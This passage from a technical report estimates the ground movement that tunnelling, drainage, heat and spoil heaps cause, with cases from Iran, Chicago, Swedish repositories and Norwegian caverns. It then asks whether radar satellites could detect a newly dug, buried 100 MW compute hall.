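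CSIS also warns against estimating depth from spoil, as some open-source estimates do when they put the halls 80 to 100 m below the surface. In the example above, a 500 m tunnel that slopes down at 1 in 10 ends 50 m below its entrance. A tunnel of the same length that runs level or climbs 50 m produces the same heap. The height of the mountain above the portals is a better guide, but only if the tunnels run roughly level.

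### Movement above the tunnel entrances

Open Nuclear Network's *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring* appears to contain the only published interferometric result for Pickaxe Mountain. The result comes from applying the small-baseline method to 201 descending and 192 ascending Sentinel-1 images from 2014 to 2022. The maps show what the article calls subtle deformations. The strongest movement directly above the tunnel entrances accelerated in late 2020 and early 2021, when excavation started.

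The timing is good evidence that the construction caused the movement. The series includes about six years of data from before the digging, and both viewing directions cover the site. But the article does not give the movement in millimetres, and nobody could check it on the ground.

It is less clear that the tunnels caused the movement. To make an entrance in a mountainside, crews cut back the slope and push loose rock aside, and both can creep or settle for years. This work began at the same time as the tunnelling, so the timing of the movement does not show which caused it. Points on similar slopes with earthworks but no tunnel would be a useful comparison.

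Movement caused by tunnelling would also be easiest to detect near an entrance, because little rock lies above the tunnel there. For a tunnel with a cross-section of 40 m², a K of 0.5 and a volume loss of 1 per cent, which is high for hard rock, the trough formula gives 16 mm of surface settlement if the tunnel is 20 m deep and 3 mm if it is 100 m deep. A radar signal at the entrances is therefore poor evidence that InSAR could detect the halls deeper inside.

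Groundwater may have added to the movement. Albright and colleagues report that water flowed persistently from the main eastern entrance and suggest that unexpected geology had delayed work there. Drainage could lower the ground over a much wider area than the entrance, as it did above the Swiss tunnels.

### Disputed claims about Fordow

Besides brightness and phase, analysts can use the coherence between images, which drops where something has disturbed the surface. This method, called coherent change detection, can reveal faint vehicle tracks that leave the brightness almost unchanged, but it does not measure how far the ground has moved.

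Open Nuclear Network used both coherence and interferometry at West Mynkuduk, a uranium mine in Kazakhstan. The operators dissolve the ore underground and pump up the solution, so they leave no heaps of waste rock. Coherence across 43 images taken between July 2021 and July 2022 showed where people had disturbed the surface. The interferometric series showed where the ground had moved, and so where on the site the operators were probably extracting uranium.

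Both methods have also been applied to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant reportedly at least 80 m underground. On 22 June 2025, American aircraft dropped 12 of their heaviest penetrating bombs there, leaving six craters above a ventilation shaft. Interferometry might show whether the ground above the halls had sunk, which would suggest the halls had collapsed.

In the *GEOAI February 2026 Newsletter* (GEOAI, 2026), a group at Lebanon's national remote sensing centre wrote that several InSAR analyses then in circulation looked questionable or did not explain their methods clearly. The group had earlier studied the strike with coherent change detection and announced its own Sentinel-1 interferometry. It called the processing rigorous but gave no image dates, reference point or measurements. Without those details, none of these claims is good evidence that the halls collapsed or survived.

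Bombs throw rock and dust over the ground around a crater, and coherence there can fall too low for the phase to be usable, as it did around the summit of Mount Mantap. Filtering and unwrapping can still turn that phase into a smooth patch that looks like subsidence. A convincing study of Fordow would have to leave out areas of low coherence and show that pairs of images from before the strike, processed with the same settings, do not produce a similar patch.

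## Ground movement caused by underground heat: the Chicago Loop

Digging and draining move the ground mostly during construction and the years just after it, but heat can keep moving it for as long as people use the space. Trains, boilers and computers give off heat, some of which passes through the walls into the ground and changes its volume. Alessandro Rotta Loria, an engineer at Northwestern University, calculated that underground heat could raise parts of central Chicago by up to 12 mm and lower others by up to 8 mm. Nobody appears to have measured these movements at the surface.

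### How heat spreads through the ground

Warm air in a basement heats the wall, and the heat then passes from each layer of soil or rock to the cooler layer behind it. After a time t, it has spread a distance of roughly

√(κt)

where κ is the thermal diffusivity, the ground's ability to conduct heat divided by the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of it by 1°C. Hökmark, Lönnqvist and Fälth (2010), in *THM-issues in repository rock*, put that second quantity at 2.06 MJ for the hard rock at Forsmark in Sweden. With a conductivity of 3 W per metre per °C, typical of granite, κ is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s. In wet clay it is nearer 0.6 × 10⁻⁶.

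| Time | Distance in wet clay | Distance in granite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 m | 7 m |
| 10 years | 14 m | 22 m |
| 70 years | 36 m | 58 m |
| 1,000 years | 140 m | 220 m |

Heat takes four times as long to travel twice as far, because the distance it travels grows with the square root of time. Near a large wall that stays at one temperature, the ground at the distance in the table has warmed by nearly half as much as the wall, and the ground at twice that distance by about a sixth as much as the wall.

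The leak also weakens with time, because the ground behind the wall warms up and draws less heat from it. If the wall is 10°C warmer than the granite originally was, about 2.5 W passes through each square metre after a year and 0.8 W after ten years. Flowing groundwater can carry heat much further than conduction, and in one direction, so these distances apply best to tight rock and clay.

### Why rock expands and some clay contracts

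Minerals expand when they warm because their atoms vibrate more strongly and take up more room. The rock types that Hökmark and colleagues considered lengthen by 7.2 to 8.1 millionths of their length for each °C of warming. A free-standing 100 m column of such rock would grow by about 7 to 8 mm if it warmed by 10°C. In the ground, the surrounding rock resists sideways expansion, so more of the expansion goes upwards.

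Soft clay can instead contract when it warms. Its particles are loosely packed with a lot of water between them, and water expands roughly ten times as much as the minerals. Warming therefore raises the water pressure and reduces the effective stress. It also weakens the contacts between particles. As the extra pressure drives water out, the particles pack more tightly and the layer thins. Most of this contraction remains if the clay cools again. Clay once compressed by a heavier load, such as an ice sheet, is already tightly packed and tends to expand like rock.

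In Chicago, the soft and stiff clays contract when they warm, while the hard clay, sand and limestone expand, according to Northwestern University's *The ground is deforming, and buildings aren’t ready* (2023).

### How far warm rock lifts the surface

For a compact body of warm rock, the uplift directly above its centre is approximately

u ≈ (1+ν)αΔT·V/(πd²)

Here u is the uplift, α is the fraction by which the rock lengthens per °C, ΔT is the average warming, V is the warmed volume and d is the depth of its centre. Poisson's ratio, ν, describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed, and is about 0.24 at Forsmark. The formula assumes flat ground, uniform elastic rock and a warm body much smaller than its depth.

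If 200,000 m³ of granite at a depth of 100 m warms by 10°C, the surface rises by 0.6 mm, assuming a linear thermal expansion coefficient of 7.7 millionths per °C. The same warming at 200 m would raise the surface by only 0.15 mm. The uplift has the same shape as the one Wei modelled above an expanding cavity at Punggye-ri.

The warmed volume multiplied by the warming is proportional to the heat stored in the rock, so the formula can also be written

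u ≈ (1+ν)αQ/(πCd²)

where Q is the stored heat and C is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre by 1°C. A small hot body and a large lukewarm one therefore lift the surface equally if they hold the same heat at the same depth. The example above needs about 1.1 GWh, as much as a 130 kW heater gives off in a year. If the heat spreads evenly in all directions, the uplift does not change until some of it reaches the surface and escapes. In granite, heat takes about two centuries to spread 100 m, so a hall at that depth would keep adding to the uplift throughout any plausible working life.

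A city is different because it warms a wide, shallow layer. *Analytical Modeling of Thermal Shield-Induced Tilt Noise in Lunar Regolith* (2026), a paper about instruments on the Moon, derives the uplift for that case. For a layer of thickness h, warmed evenly by ΔT, it is

u ≈ 2(1+ν)αΔT·h

Adding up the contributions of many compact bodies side by side gives the same answer. The answer does not depend on depth as long as the warm layer is much wider than it is deep.

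### Sensors and a model in Chicago

The Loop, Chicago's central business district, has subway tunnels, underground garages and hundreds of basements close together. Rotta Loria's team placed more than 150 temperature sensors in its basements, tunnels, garages and streets below ground level. The team also buried sensors in Grant Park, beside Lake Michigan, away from buildings and tunnels.

Three years of readings showed that the ground beneath the Loop was often 10°C warmer than beneath the park. The air in underground structures was up to 25°C warmer than undisturbed ground. *Deformations caused by subsurface heat islands* (Rotta Loria, 2023) cites a review that found warming of 0.1 to 2.5°C a decade beneath various cities, down to a depth of 100 m.

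He then built a three-dimensional computer model of the district and entered the temperatures of the ground surface and the underground spaces. The model calculates how heat and groundwater flow and how each soil layer deforms. The simulation starts in 1951, when Chicago completed the subway tunnels and the underground district had nearly its present layout, and runs to 2051. Rotta Loria published the results in the journal *Communications Engineering* in July 2023.

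The sensors measured only temperature. All the figures for ground movement come from the model, including the 12 mm of heave and the 8 mm of settlement where clay contracts under the weight of a building. The modelled ground temperatures agree with recent readings from the middle of the Loop, which gives the heat part of the model some support. This agreement is only weak evidence for the predicted movements, because they also depend on how much each layer expands or contracts per degree.

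The size of the heave is at least plausible. If the surface of a wide area of clay stays 10°C warmer for 70 years, the warming summed over depth is about 1.13 × 10 × 36, or 410 °C·m. With α = 10 × 10⁻⁶ per °C and ν = 0.3, the wide-layer formula gives 11 mm. The real ground is not uniform, and its contracting layers would offset some of the expansion.

It is less clear how much more the ground will move. In Northwestern University's account, Rotta Loria describes many downtown foundations as settling "slowly but continuously". According to his conference paper, however, the ground has nearly reached a steady temperature, and further warming and movement will be limited. That would mean most of the thermal movement in the Loop is already over. The paper is the better guide because it reports the simulation's results directly.

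### Looking for the movement in Chicago's radar record

Debra Laefer, an engineer at New York University who took no part in the study, thought movements of 8 to 12 mm were becoming large enough to measure in the field (Derouin 2023, *Urban heat islands effects extend underground too*). But no published levelling survey or InSAR study appears to have tested the model's predictions, and Rotta Loria himself calls the study exploratory.

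Old levelling records would be hard to interpret because, as Laefer notes, some buildings settled by more than a metre in Chicago's soft clay when the subway was built, more than a hundred times the computed effect of heat. The wide-layer uplift grows with the square root of time, so about three-quarters of the movement between 1951 and 2021 would have happened before the usable radar archive begins in 1991. If the total was 12 mm, only about 0.5 mm would have occurred in the six years from 2015 to 2021.

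Ohenhen and colleagues mapped Chicago for exactly those years in *Land subsidence risk to infrastructure in US metropolises* (2025), a satellite study of the 28 most populous US cities. Virginia Tech (2025), where the work was done, reports that Chicago is sinking by about 2 mm a year. At that rate the city sank by about 12 mm in six years, more than 20 times the thermal movement expected in the same period.

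The study attributes most urban sinking to groundwater extraction. In WTTW News' *Chicago Among Major US Cities That Are Slowly Sinking* (2025), Manoochehr Shirzaei, one of the study's researchers, says Chicago is sinking because of pumping and the slow adjustment of the Earth's crust since the ice sheets melted. Pumping has lowered the city's groundwater level by as much as 270 m since 1864. About 10 per cent of the city sinks faster than 3 mm a year.

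The effect of the ice sheets varies so gradually from place to place that it nearly cancels when an analyst compares the Loop with ground a few kilometres away. Groundwater is a bigger problem because it can move one neighbourhood and not the next. *Surface Deformation of New York City from Multitemporal Interferometric Analysis* (2023) shows both effects in Sentinel-1 data. Most of New York was sinking, with a median rate of 1.5 mm a year along the line of sight. Local patches of uplift and sinking stood out once the researchers subtracted a model of the ice-sheet effect. They attribute the uplift in one patch to returning groundwater, but an analyst looking for underground heat could easily have mistaken that uplift for thermal expansion.

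### Uplift above nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel gives off heat for thousands of years, so repository planners have to calculate how it will affect the rock. Hökmark and colleagues modelled the repository planned at Forsmark, with about 6,000 canisters roughly 460 m below the surface, spaced far enough apart to keep the clay around each one below 100°C. In their model, the ground above rises by a maximum of about 75 mm, averaged over a square 400 m on a side, after 1,000 years.

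By the wide-layer formula, an uplift of 75 mm corresponds to at least 10°C of warming through nearly 400 m of rock. The average rate of uplift is under 0.1 mm a year. The ground must rise faster at first, because the fuel gives off the most heat when it is fresh, but even a rate several times the average would be hard to detect by radar within a decade.

Other repository studies give larger figures. *Assessing the hydraulic and mechanical impacts of heat generating radioactive waste*, which uses data from a French claystone, calculates an uplift of 9 to 13 cm. An older report by SKI, then Sweden's nuclear power inspectorate, mentions about 1 m. It explains that the peak can come so late because the rock as a whole keeps gaining heat until the warmth reaches the surface and escapes, and its total heat typically starts to fall only after about 10,000 years. Rock like Forsmark's would have to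 warm by something like 50°C through a whole kilometre to rise 1 m, so that figure probably assumes a hotter design or a rock that expands more, such as salt.

No repository has held hot waste long enough to test these forecasts, but researchers have measured how heated rock expands underground. In the late 1970s, a Swedish and American team installed electric heaters in granite about 340 m down in a disused iron mine at Stripa, Sweden. The temperatures closely matched conduction theory, but the rock moved less than elastic theory predicted, probably because existing fractures closed and absorbed some of the expansion. The Forsmark model treats the rock as a uniform elastic block, so its forecast of 75 mm may be somewhat too high.

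### Yearly cycles in temperature and moisture

The ground also warms and cools every year. In granite, this yearly temperature swing fades within a few metres of the surface. If the surface temperature varies by 10°C either side of its average, the wide-layer formula gives a rise and fall of about 0.5 mm either side of the mean, which is as much as the thermal movement expected in the Loop over six years.

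Buildings move more than the rock does, and in a city most radar echoes come from buildings. An unheated steel frame 30 m high rises and falls by about 5 mm either side of its average height if its temperature varies by 15°C either way. A yearly cycle like this can look like a slow trend, depending on the season in which the series begins. If A is the size of the swing either side of the mean, the false rate can reach about

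6A/(πT²)

after T years. For A = 5 mm, that is 1 mm a year in a three-year series and 0.1 mm a year in a ten-year one. The second figure is still about as large as the average thermal movement in Chicago.

Analysts can remove most of a regular cycle by fitting a yearly wave and a straight line together. The effect of moisture is harder to remove because it does not repeat exactly. Clay near the surface swells in a wet winter and shrinks in a dry summer, sometimes by more than a centimetre, and a run of dry years can lower the ground for several years. Subtracting the movement of nearby points helps where they have the same weather, soil and type of building as the point being measured. But in the Loop, a tower on deep foundations may stand next to a street on soft clay, and the two respond differently to a dry summer.

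## How much a buried compute hall would move the ground

A buried compute hall would combine several of the effects described so far. Its builders would dig out the hall and perhaps drain the surrounding rock, which the servers would then heat for years. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the resulting movement, so the figures below are new estimates from standard formulas. They assume an example hall that gives off 100 MW of heat, has a volume of 300,000 m³ and lies 100 m deep in hard rock. They give the order of magnitude of each effect, and movement at a real site could easily differ from them by a factor of two or three.

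### How large a 100 MW hall would be

For an AI data centre, 100 MW is fairly modest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and permits, lists 96 with a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment, an average of about 157 MW. They range from under 50 MW to 1,037 MW. Average power use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so a hall that gave off 100 MW of heat around the clock would need a capacity of about 125 to 170 MW.

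Underground data centres are a small part of the market, and according to District Energy's *Bunkers, Mines, and Caverns* (2026), most reuse old mines and bunkers. Pionen, a former civil defence bunker under Stockholm, is about 30 m down. The trade publication Silverlinings gives depths of 26 m for a site in Missouri, 38 m for one in Kansas and 67 m for Iron Mountain's site in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania.

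The largest of these sites with detailed public figures is Lefdal, a former olivine mine beside a Norwegian fjord. DCD's *Data mining* (2025) describes a level with 14 side chambers, called streets, and 80 MW of capacity. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* lists 75 chambers and 120,000 m² of potential floor space for the whole mine, an average of 1,600 m² per chamber. The roof is 16 m high, according to Datacentre Solutions' *Intelligent industrialisation of the data centre*. At that size, the 14 chambers would hold about 360,000 m³, or 4,500 m³ per megawatt. At that ratio, 100 MW would need about 450,000 m³.

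Miners cut those chambers to extract olivine, so they are larger than a data centre needs, and the buildings inside them are much more compact. DCD describes standard data halls that are 12 m high, with up to 800 m² of computer space per floor and 10 to 15 MW per hall. Ten of these halls would occupy roughly 100,000 m³, excluding corridors, transformers and cooling plant.

Surface buildings give an intermediate figure for the volume that 100 MW needs. Epoch AI's *Meta Montgomery* projects 358 MW of computing power for a campus in Alabama that Meta is enlarging to about 121,000 m². If both figures describe the finished site, 100 MW takes up about 34,000 m², or about 300,000 m³ with rooms 9 m high.

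Engineers have built caverns that large. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern* (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) compares some of the world's biggest. The cavern of the Cirata hydroelectric plant in Indonesia, in use since 1988, has a volume of 320,000 m³ and lies under 100 m of rock, so it closely matches the example in size and depth. The cavern in the title, dug for the Hyper-Kamiokande neutrino detector in Japan, is just as large but 600 m down.

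### Closing walls and lost weight

Before crews dig the hall, the rock inside it presses outwards on the rock around it. Once they remove that rock, the walls move slightly inwards, which lowers the surface above. Removing so much weight also lets the rock underneath spring back, which pushes the surface up.

The formulas for both movements assume elastic rock, which deforms in proportion to the load and recovers fully when the load goes. They need three properties of the rock:

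- a density of 2,700 kg/m³;
- a shear modulus G, which measures resistance to a change of shape, of 10 GPa;
- a Poisson's ratio ν of 0.25.

These values correspond to a bulk modulus of about 17 GPa, between the 25 GPa of unbroken granite and the 5 GPa that would explain the sinking above the Gotthard road tunnel.

At a depth d of 100 m, the weight of the rock above produces a pressure p of 2,700 × 9.81 × 100 Pa, or 2.65 MPa. Treat the hall as a sphere of the same volume V, which has a radius a of 41.5 m. When the pressure on its wall disappears, the wall moves inwards by pa/4G, or 2.7 mm. Multiplied by the area of the sphere, this gives the closure, the volume that the hall loses:

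ΔV = 0.75 · V · p/G

The closure is about 60 m³, or 0.02 per cent of the hall. A shrinking sphere lowers the surface in the same pattern as an expanding one raises it, so the Mogi model that Wei applied to Punggye-ri also gives the sinking directly above the hall:

s = (1−ν)ΔV/(πd²)

This comes to 1.4 mm.

The removed rock has a mass of 810,000 tonnes and a weight W of 7.9 × 10⁹ N. Apostol (2016), in *Elastic Equilibrium of the Half-Space Revisited. Mindlin and Boussinesq Problems*, derives how far a vertical force buried in elastic rock moves the surface. Directly above the force, his result becomes

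u = (3−2ν)W/(4πGd)

The American engineer Raymond Mindlin first solved this problem in 1936. His equation, which Eaton (2014) sets out in a student thesis, gives the same answer. Losing the weight raises the surface by 1.6 mm.

The two movements almost cancel, leaving a rise of about 0.16 mm. Substituting ρgd for p, where ρ is the density and g is gravity, shows why. Both movements are then proportional to W/(Gd), and the difference between them is

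u − s = νW/(4πGd)

A bigger hall, softer rock or a shallower site increases both movements in the same proportion, so they always cancel to about the same degree.

The sinking is concentrated above the hall, while the rise spreads further. At a horizontal distance of 100 m, 0.5 mm of sinking and 0.9 mm of rise combine to give a net rise of 0.4 mm, more than at the centre. If the removed rock were heaped 300 m from the hall, its weight would push the ground above the hall down by 0.3 mm, more than the net rise there. The servers hardly affect the net movement. Lefdal's commercial director expects future units of about 16 tonnes, and even 330 of them would weigh less than 1 per cent as much as the removed rock.

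### What the simple formulas leave out

The Mogi model treats the cavity as a point and, according to a University of South Florida teaching page, is strictly correct only if the radius is at most a third of the depth. In the example the radius is 0.415 of the depth, and the error is roughly the cube of this ratio, or 7 per cent. That would hardly matter for the sinking alone, but 7 per cent of 1.4 mm is 0.1 mm, which is most of the remaining rise. We therefore can't tell from the example whether the surface would end up slightly higher or lower.

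*Magma intrusion and deformation predictions* (Masterlark, 2007) lists the model's other assumptions, which include flat ground and rock with the same properties everywhere and in every direction, but few hillsides meet these assumptions.

Horizontal stress has a much larger effect. The calculation assumed that the rock presses equally from all sides. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, notes that in Norway the measured horizontal stress is often much higher than the vertical. It pushes the side walls inwards and the roof upwards, much as squeezing the sides of a rubber ball makes it taller. If k is the ratio of horizontal to vertical stress, the elastic solution for a small spherical hole with ν = 0.25 gives a net rise directly above it of

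(2.74k − 2.49) · W/(4πGd)

For k = 1, this is the 0.16 mm found above. The surface sinks by 0.7 mm for k = 0.5 and rises by 3.6 mm for k = 3. Anyone interpreting a radar map of a hard-rock site therefore cannot assume that a new cavern would lower the ground.

The layout matters less. With equal stresses, closure of a single hall 1,000 m long, 20 m wide and 15 m high lowers the surface above its middle by 0.4 mm, and the lost weight raises it by 0.6 mm. A more practical design is ten parallel halls, each 200 m long, 15 m wide and 10 m high, with 15 m of rock between them. The pillars between the halls then carry about twice their original load. If the rock has a stiffness of 25 GPa, the pillars, which are 10 m high, shorten by 1.1 mm, and the lost weight raises the surface by about 1 mm. Sagging roofs add a little to the sinking.

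A sports hall at Gjøvik, Norway, provides a rare check on this kind of calculation. Olsson and Nilsen (2025), in *Guide to EUROCK 2025 Pre-Congress tour*, describe it as a cavern 61 m wide, 95 m long and 25 m high under only 25 to 55 m of gneiss. Crews dug out 140,000 m³ between 1991 and 1993. The horizontal stress was 3 to 5 MPa and the vertical stress was below 1 MPa.

Engineers at Gjøvik used computer models of the hall's actual shape and the measured stresses, because a point-like sphere cannot represent a hall wider than the thickness of its rock cover. The models predicted that the roof would move by 5 to 10 mm. To test this, instruments in boreholes measured how much the rock stretched between the roof and the surface, and surveyors levelled the tops of the boreholes. Together, these measurements showed a maximum roof movement of about 7 mm. The movement slowed after crews reached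 the full width and stopped after about 300 days. Olsson and Nilsen do not report how much of it reached the surface, but it was probably less than 7 mm, even though the roof was very wide and close to the surface.

### Loosened ground

Blasting can crack the rock around a hall, and blocks can slip along existing fractures. This movement is inelastic and permanent. If the walls move inward and the hall loses 0.5 per cent of its volume, ΔV is 1,500 m³, 25 times the elastic value, and the surface sinks by 36 mm.

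This figure is not quite comparable with the 0.7 per cent volume loss at Crossrail, which refers to the volume of the trough at the surface. USF gives the ratio of trough volume to closure volume as 2(1−ν), which is 1.5 here. The trough is larger because the surrounding rock is compressible and loses a little volume too. If the trough itself has a volume of 1,500 m³, it is 24 mm deep at its centre.

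Ground that breaks up and slides also tends to sink over a narrower area than elastic rock. With the Gaussian shape that engineers use for metro tunnels and a K of 0.5, the same 1,500 m³ would make a trough 95 mm deep above a compact hall, but only 12 mm deep above a hall 1,000 m long. A loss of 0.5 per cent would therefore probably sink the ground by centimetres, but the depth depends heavily on the shape of the hall and how the ground fails.

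Such a loss is plausible in weak or badly fractured rock. In good granite or gneiss it would mean something had gone wrong, and the builders would probably add support before the loss grew that large.

### Drainage

Measured settlement above drained tunnels in hard rock ranges from nothing detectable at Ferden to 12 cm at the Gotthard. The upper end probably does not apply to a hall 100 m deep. The Alpine tunnels were mostly deeper and could lower the water pressure much further, through a much greater thickness of rock, whereas the pressure at the level of the example hall starts at no more than about 1 MPa.

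If the water table fell to the level of the hall, water pressure in the top 100 m of rock would fall by about 0.5 MPa on average. By the formula that Zangerl and colleagues used, the surface would sink by 0.5 mm if the rock were as stiff as unbroken granite and by 2.5 mm if it were as soft as the rock at the Gotthard. Water can also drain upwards into the hall from the rock below. If the pressure also fell by 0.5 MPa through another 300 m of rock, the surface would sink by a total of 2 mm in the stiff rock and 10 mm in the soft rock.

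Soft sediment over the rock could add several centimetres, as in the earlier clay example.

It is equally possible that the ground would hardly move. Asaoka and colleagues report only limited groundwater inflow at the Hyper-Kamiokande cavern, although it is 600 m down. Drainage is the hardest effect of digging to predict without boreholes at the site.

### Heat from the servers

Once the hall is running, its walls warm the surrounding rock. Suppose they stay 20°C warmer than the rock originally was. That is probably too high, because Silverlinings reports air at 18 to 20°C in the Missouri data centre, only a few degrees warmer than undisturbed ground in that region.

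The ten parallel halls have about 103,000 m² of wall, roof and floor. With the thermal properties given earlier for granite, about 9 GWh of heat enters the rock in the first year. That is enough to warm a layer 7.6 m thick by the full 20°C, though the warming extends further and fades with distance.

Spread over the 60,000 m² that the halls and pillars occupy, the heat raises the surface above the centre by about 2 mm in the first year. The thermal formula would give nearly 5 mm if the same heat were concentrated at one point 100 m down. Because the stored heat grows with the square root of time, so does the uplift, which reaches about 4 mm in four years and 6.6 mm in ten. The rise slows to about 0.4 mm a year between the fifth and tenth years.

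The heating experiment at Stripa suggests that the real figures would be lower, because fractures absorbed some of the expansion there. The pillars would be warm throughout within a few years. Most of the heat would then pass through the roofs and floors, and the square-root rule would be only approximate.

The next table shows the ground movement for different values of power, depth and stiffness, assuming 3,000 m³ of hall per megawatt, equal stress in all directions, and no loosening or drainage.

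| Power | Depth | G | Sinking from closure | Rise from lost weight | Net rise | Rise from heat in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100 m | 10 GPa | 1.4 mm | 1.6 mm | 0.16 mm | 2.1 mm |
| 10 MW | 100 m | 10 GPa | 0.14 mm | 0.16 mm | 0.02 mm | 0.3 mm |
| 300 MW | 200 m | 10 GPa | 2.1 mm | 2.4 mm | 0.24 mm | 1.8 mm |
| 100 MW | 200 m | 10 GPa | 0.7 mm | 0.8 mm | 0.08 mm | 0.9 mm |
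| 100 MW | 100 m | 3 GPa | 4.7 mm | 5.3 mm | 0.5 mm | 2.1 mm |
| 100 MW | 100 m | 15 GPa | 0.9 mm | 1.1 mm | 0.1 mm | 2.1 mm |

The rock's stiffness does not affect the thermal uplift, because softer rock expands as much when it warms. In every row, a year of heating moves the surface more than the net elastic effect of years of digging does.

### Where the other 99 megawatts go

A 100 MW hall gives off 876 GWh of heat in a year, and only about 1 per cent of that, 9 GWh, enters the rock. The rest has to leave the hall some other way, because rock conducts heat far too slowly to absorb it.

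If the cooling stopped and all the heat went into the walls, each square metre would receive about 1,000 W. A surface that receives a steady heat flow q warms by

ΔT = (2q/λ) · √(κt/π)

where λ is the conductivity of the rock, 3 W per metre per °C, and κ is its thermal diffusivity. The walls would be 20°C warmer after about half an hour and 40°C warmer after two hours. The air and the equipment would be hotter still.

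Finding enough rock would also be a problem. Storing a year's heat by warming rock 20°C would take 77 million m³ of it, a cube 425 m on a side and more than 250 times the volume of the hall. The next year's heat would need another cube. The builders would need a dense network of pipes to carry heat to every part of the rock. One year's heat would expand the rock enough to raise the ground surface by a total volume of about 29,000 m³, equivalent to 3 cm over a square kilometre.

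Water stores about twice as much heat per cubic metre as rock and can carry it away quickly. Iron Mountain's site in Pennsylvania uses a 35-acre (14-hectare) lake inside the mine, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*. If a lake of that area were 3 m deep and could warm by 10°C, it could absorb the heat from a 100 MW hall for only about two days before it had to lose heat to something else.

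A continuous flow of water or air therefore has to carry the heat to the surface. Removing 100 MW takes 2.4 m³ of water a second if the water warms by 10°C, or about 5,600 m³ of air a second if the air warms by 15°C. At 10 m/s, that much air would need openings with a total area of 560 m². Lefdal uses fjord water and has twelve heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each on one level. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes another Norwegian data centre, in a former military site inside a mountain, that draws seawater from a depth of 100 m. InSAR can detect only the small movement caused by the 1 per cent of the heat that stays underground, not the warm water or air.

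### The spoil

The builders also have to dig tunnels and rooms for equipment. At Hyper-Kamiokande, the main cavern accounts for 321,000 m³ of the total 479,000 m³. In the same proportion, the example would produce about 450,000 m³ of solid rock. With a bulking factor of 1.5, that becomes 675,000 m³ of spoil. A heap 10 m thick would cover 67,500 m², equal to a square 260 m on a side or about 675 Sentinel-1 pixels.

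The heap of excavated rock might not stay on site. At Hyper-Kamiokande, lorries took the rock away for use in embankments and concrete. But *Hyper-Kamiokande construction status and prospects* describes a yard in front of the tunnel entrance with temporary rock storage, a concrete plant and a water treatment works. Removing the rock from the example hall would take about 40,000 lorry trips at 30 tonnes a load, or nearly 30 a day if the work took as long as it did at Hyper-Kamiokande, from May 2021 to July 2025.

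At that pace the builders would dump about 5,000 m³ of spoil in the 12 days between Sentinel-1 passes. Spread 2 m thick, it would cover about 2,500 m² of ground, or 25 pixels. The new rock would bury everything that had reflected the radar before, so the true coherence of those pixels would fall to zero. The measured value would stay above zero because software estimates coherence from a limited number of pixels, and random agreement between them gives a positive result. With 20 independent samples, the estimate for completely changed ground is typically about 0.2.

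On desert or bare rock, where undisturbed ground might have a coherence of 0.8 over 12 days, that is a conspicuous drop. In a forest at C-band, undisturbed ground may have a coherence of only 0.2 or 0.3, and the fresh spoil would hardly differ from it. Felling trees to make room for the heap would show more clearly in the amplitude.

When dumping stops, the heap's bare rock surface regains coherence and radar can measure its movement. A heap 10 m thick would push the bedrock down by about 2 mm, and the broken rock keeps compacting. If it compacted by 0.5 per cent in a year, the top of the heap would sink by 5 cm, far more than the elastic rock above the hall would move. The strongest movement on a radar map of such a site could therefore easily come from the spoil heap.

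### Comparing the movements with InSAR's precision

Whether these movements would be measurable depends on the surface. *Bayesian Poroelastic Aquifer Characterization from InSAR Surface Deformation Data. Part I* (2020) estimates noise of about 3.2 mm in a single interferogram spanning nearly six months. The interferogram covers 8 by 7 km around a pumped well and has no visible errors from the orbits, the ionosphere or unwrapping. Conditions are rarely that good, and this estimate includes only the noise from changes in the surface.

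A rough comparison can start from an assumed error per image of 3 mm on bare rock, 5 mm in a city and 10 mm in forest. The forest figure is for L-band radar, since C-band gives few usable points there. With 90 images over three years, a movement halfway through the series has to be about 1.3 times the error per image to stand out, which is about 4 mm on bare rock, 7 mm in a city and 13 mm in forest. The factor of 1.3 allows for the slanted line of sight and for errors that persist from one image to the next, and sets the threshold at three times the remaining uncertainty.

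| Cause | Movement above the hall | Bare rock | City | Forest (L-band) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic rock, equal stresses | 0.2 mm up | no | no | no |
| Elastic rock, horizontal stress three times the vertical | 3.6 mm up | borderline | no | no |
| Drainage of hard rock | 0 to 10 mm down | possibly | possibly | no |
| Ten years of heat | 6.6 mm up | possibly | borderline | no |
| Loosened ground, 0.5 per cent | 24 to 36 mm down | yes | yes | yes |

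An analyst could lower the thresholds by averaging neighbouring points. The elastic and thermal movements spread over an area 150 m or more across, which on bare rock contains well over a hundred Sentinel-1 pixels. Averaging them removes most of the random noise but not the errors they share, so even averaging many pixels is unlikely to reveal a movement of 0.2 mm.

Crews would dig the hall over two to four years, so the ground would move gradually and not in the single step assumed above. Slow movement is harder to separate from drift in the reference point or the effects of a run of dry summers. The problem is greatest for thermal uplift, which would average about 0.7 mm a year. In theory, a ten-year series over bare rock would measure that rate to within 0.13 mm a year. But different programs can produce rates that differ by several millimetres a year for the same ground, as they did at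 Karaj in Iran. A rise that began on the date the hall opened and slowed in the expected way would be more convincing than the rate alone, but few analysts would know that date.

The forest column depends on data that do not yet exist for most places. NISAR's archive will not contain three years of images until 2028, and in most regions older L-band archives have fewer than 90 images for any three-year period.

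Nobody appears to have published an InSAR study of a working underground data centre, though an operator may have commissioned one privately. The European Ground Motion Service, which supplied the later data for the flooded mines in northern Spain, also covers Norway and Sweden, so anyone could check for ground movement above Lefdal or Pionen. These sites would test only part of the estimate, because miners and soldiers dug them long before the servers were installed. The recent record would contain at most the effect of the heat and of any later enlargement. Testing the whole estimate would require a newly dug hall with a known starting date, instruments on the surface, and several years of radar images from before the first blast.

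## Searching archived radar data for an undeclared excavation

If an informant names a hillside, the radar archive may hold images of it from before the digging began, when nobody had a reason to watch the site. A new satellite image shows only how the hillside looks now. The builders cannot alter the archived images, and analysts can reprocess them when software improves or a new suspicion arises. Open Nuclear Network's series for Pickaxe Mountain starts in 2014, six years before Iran announced the new site.

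### What the archive has to contain

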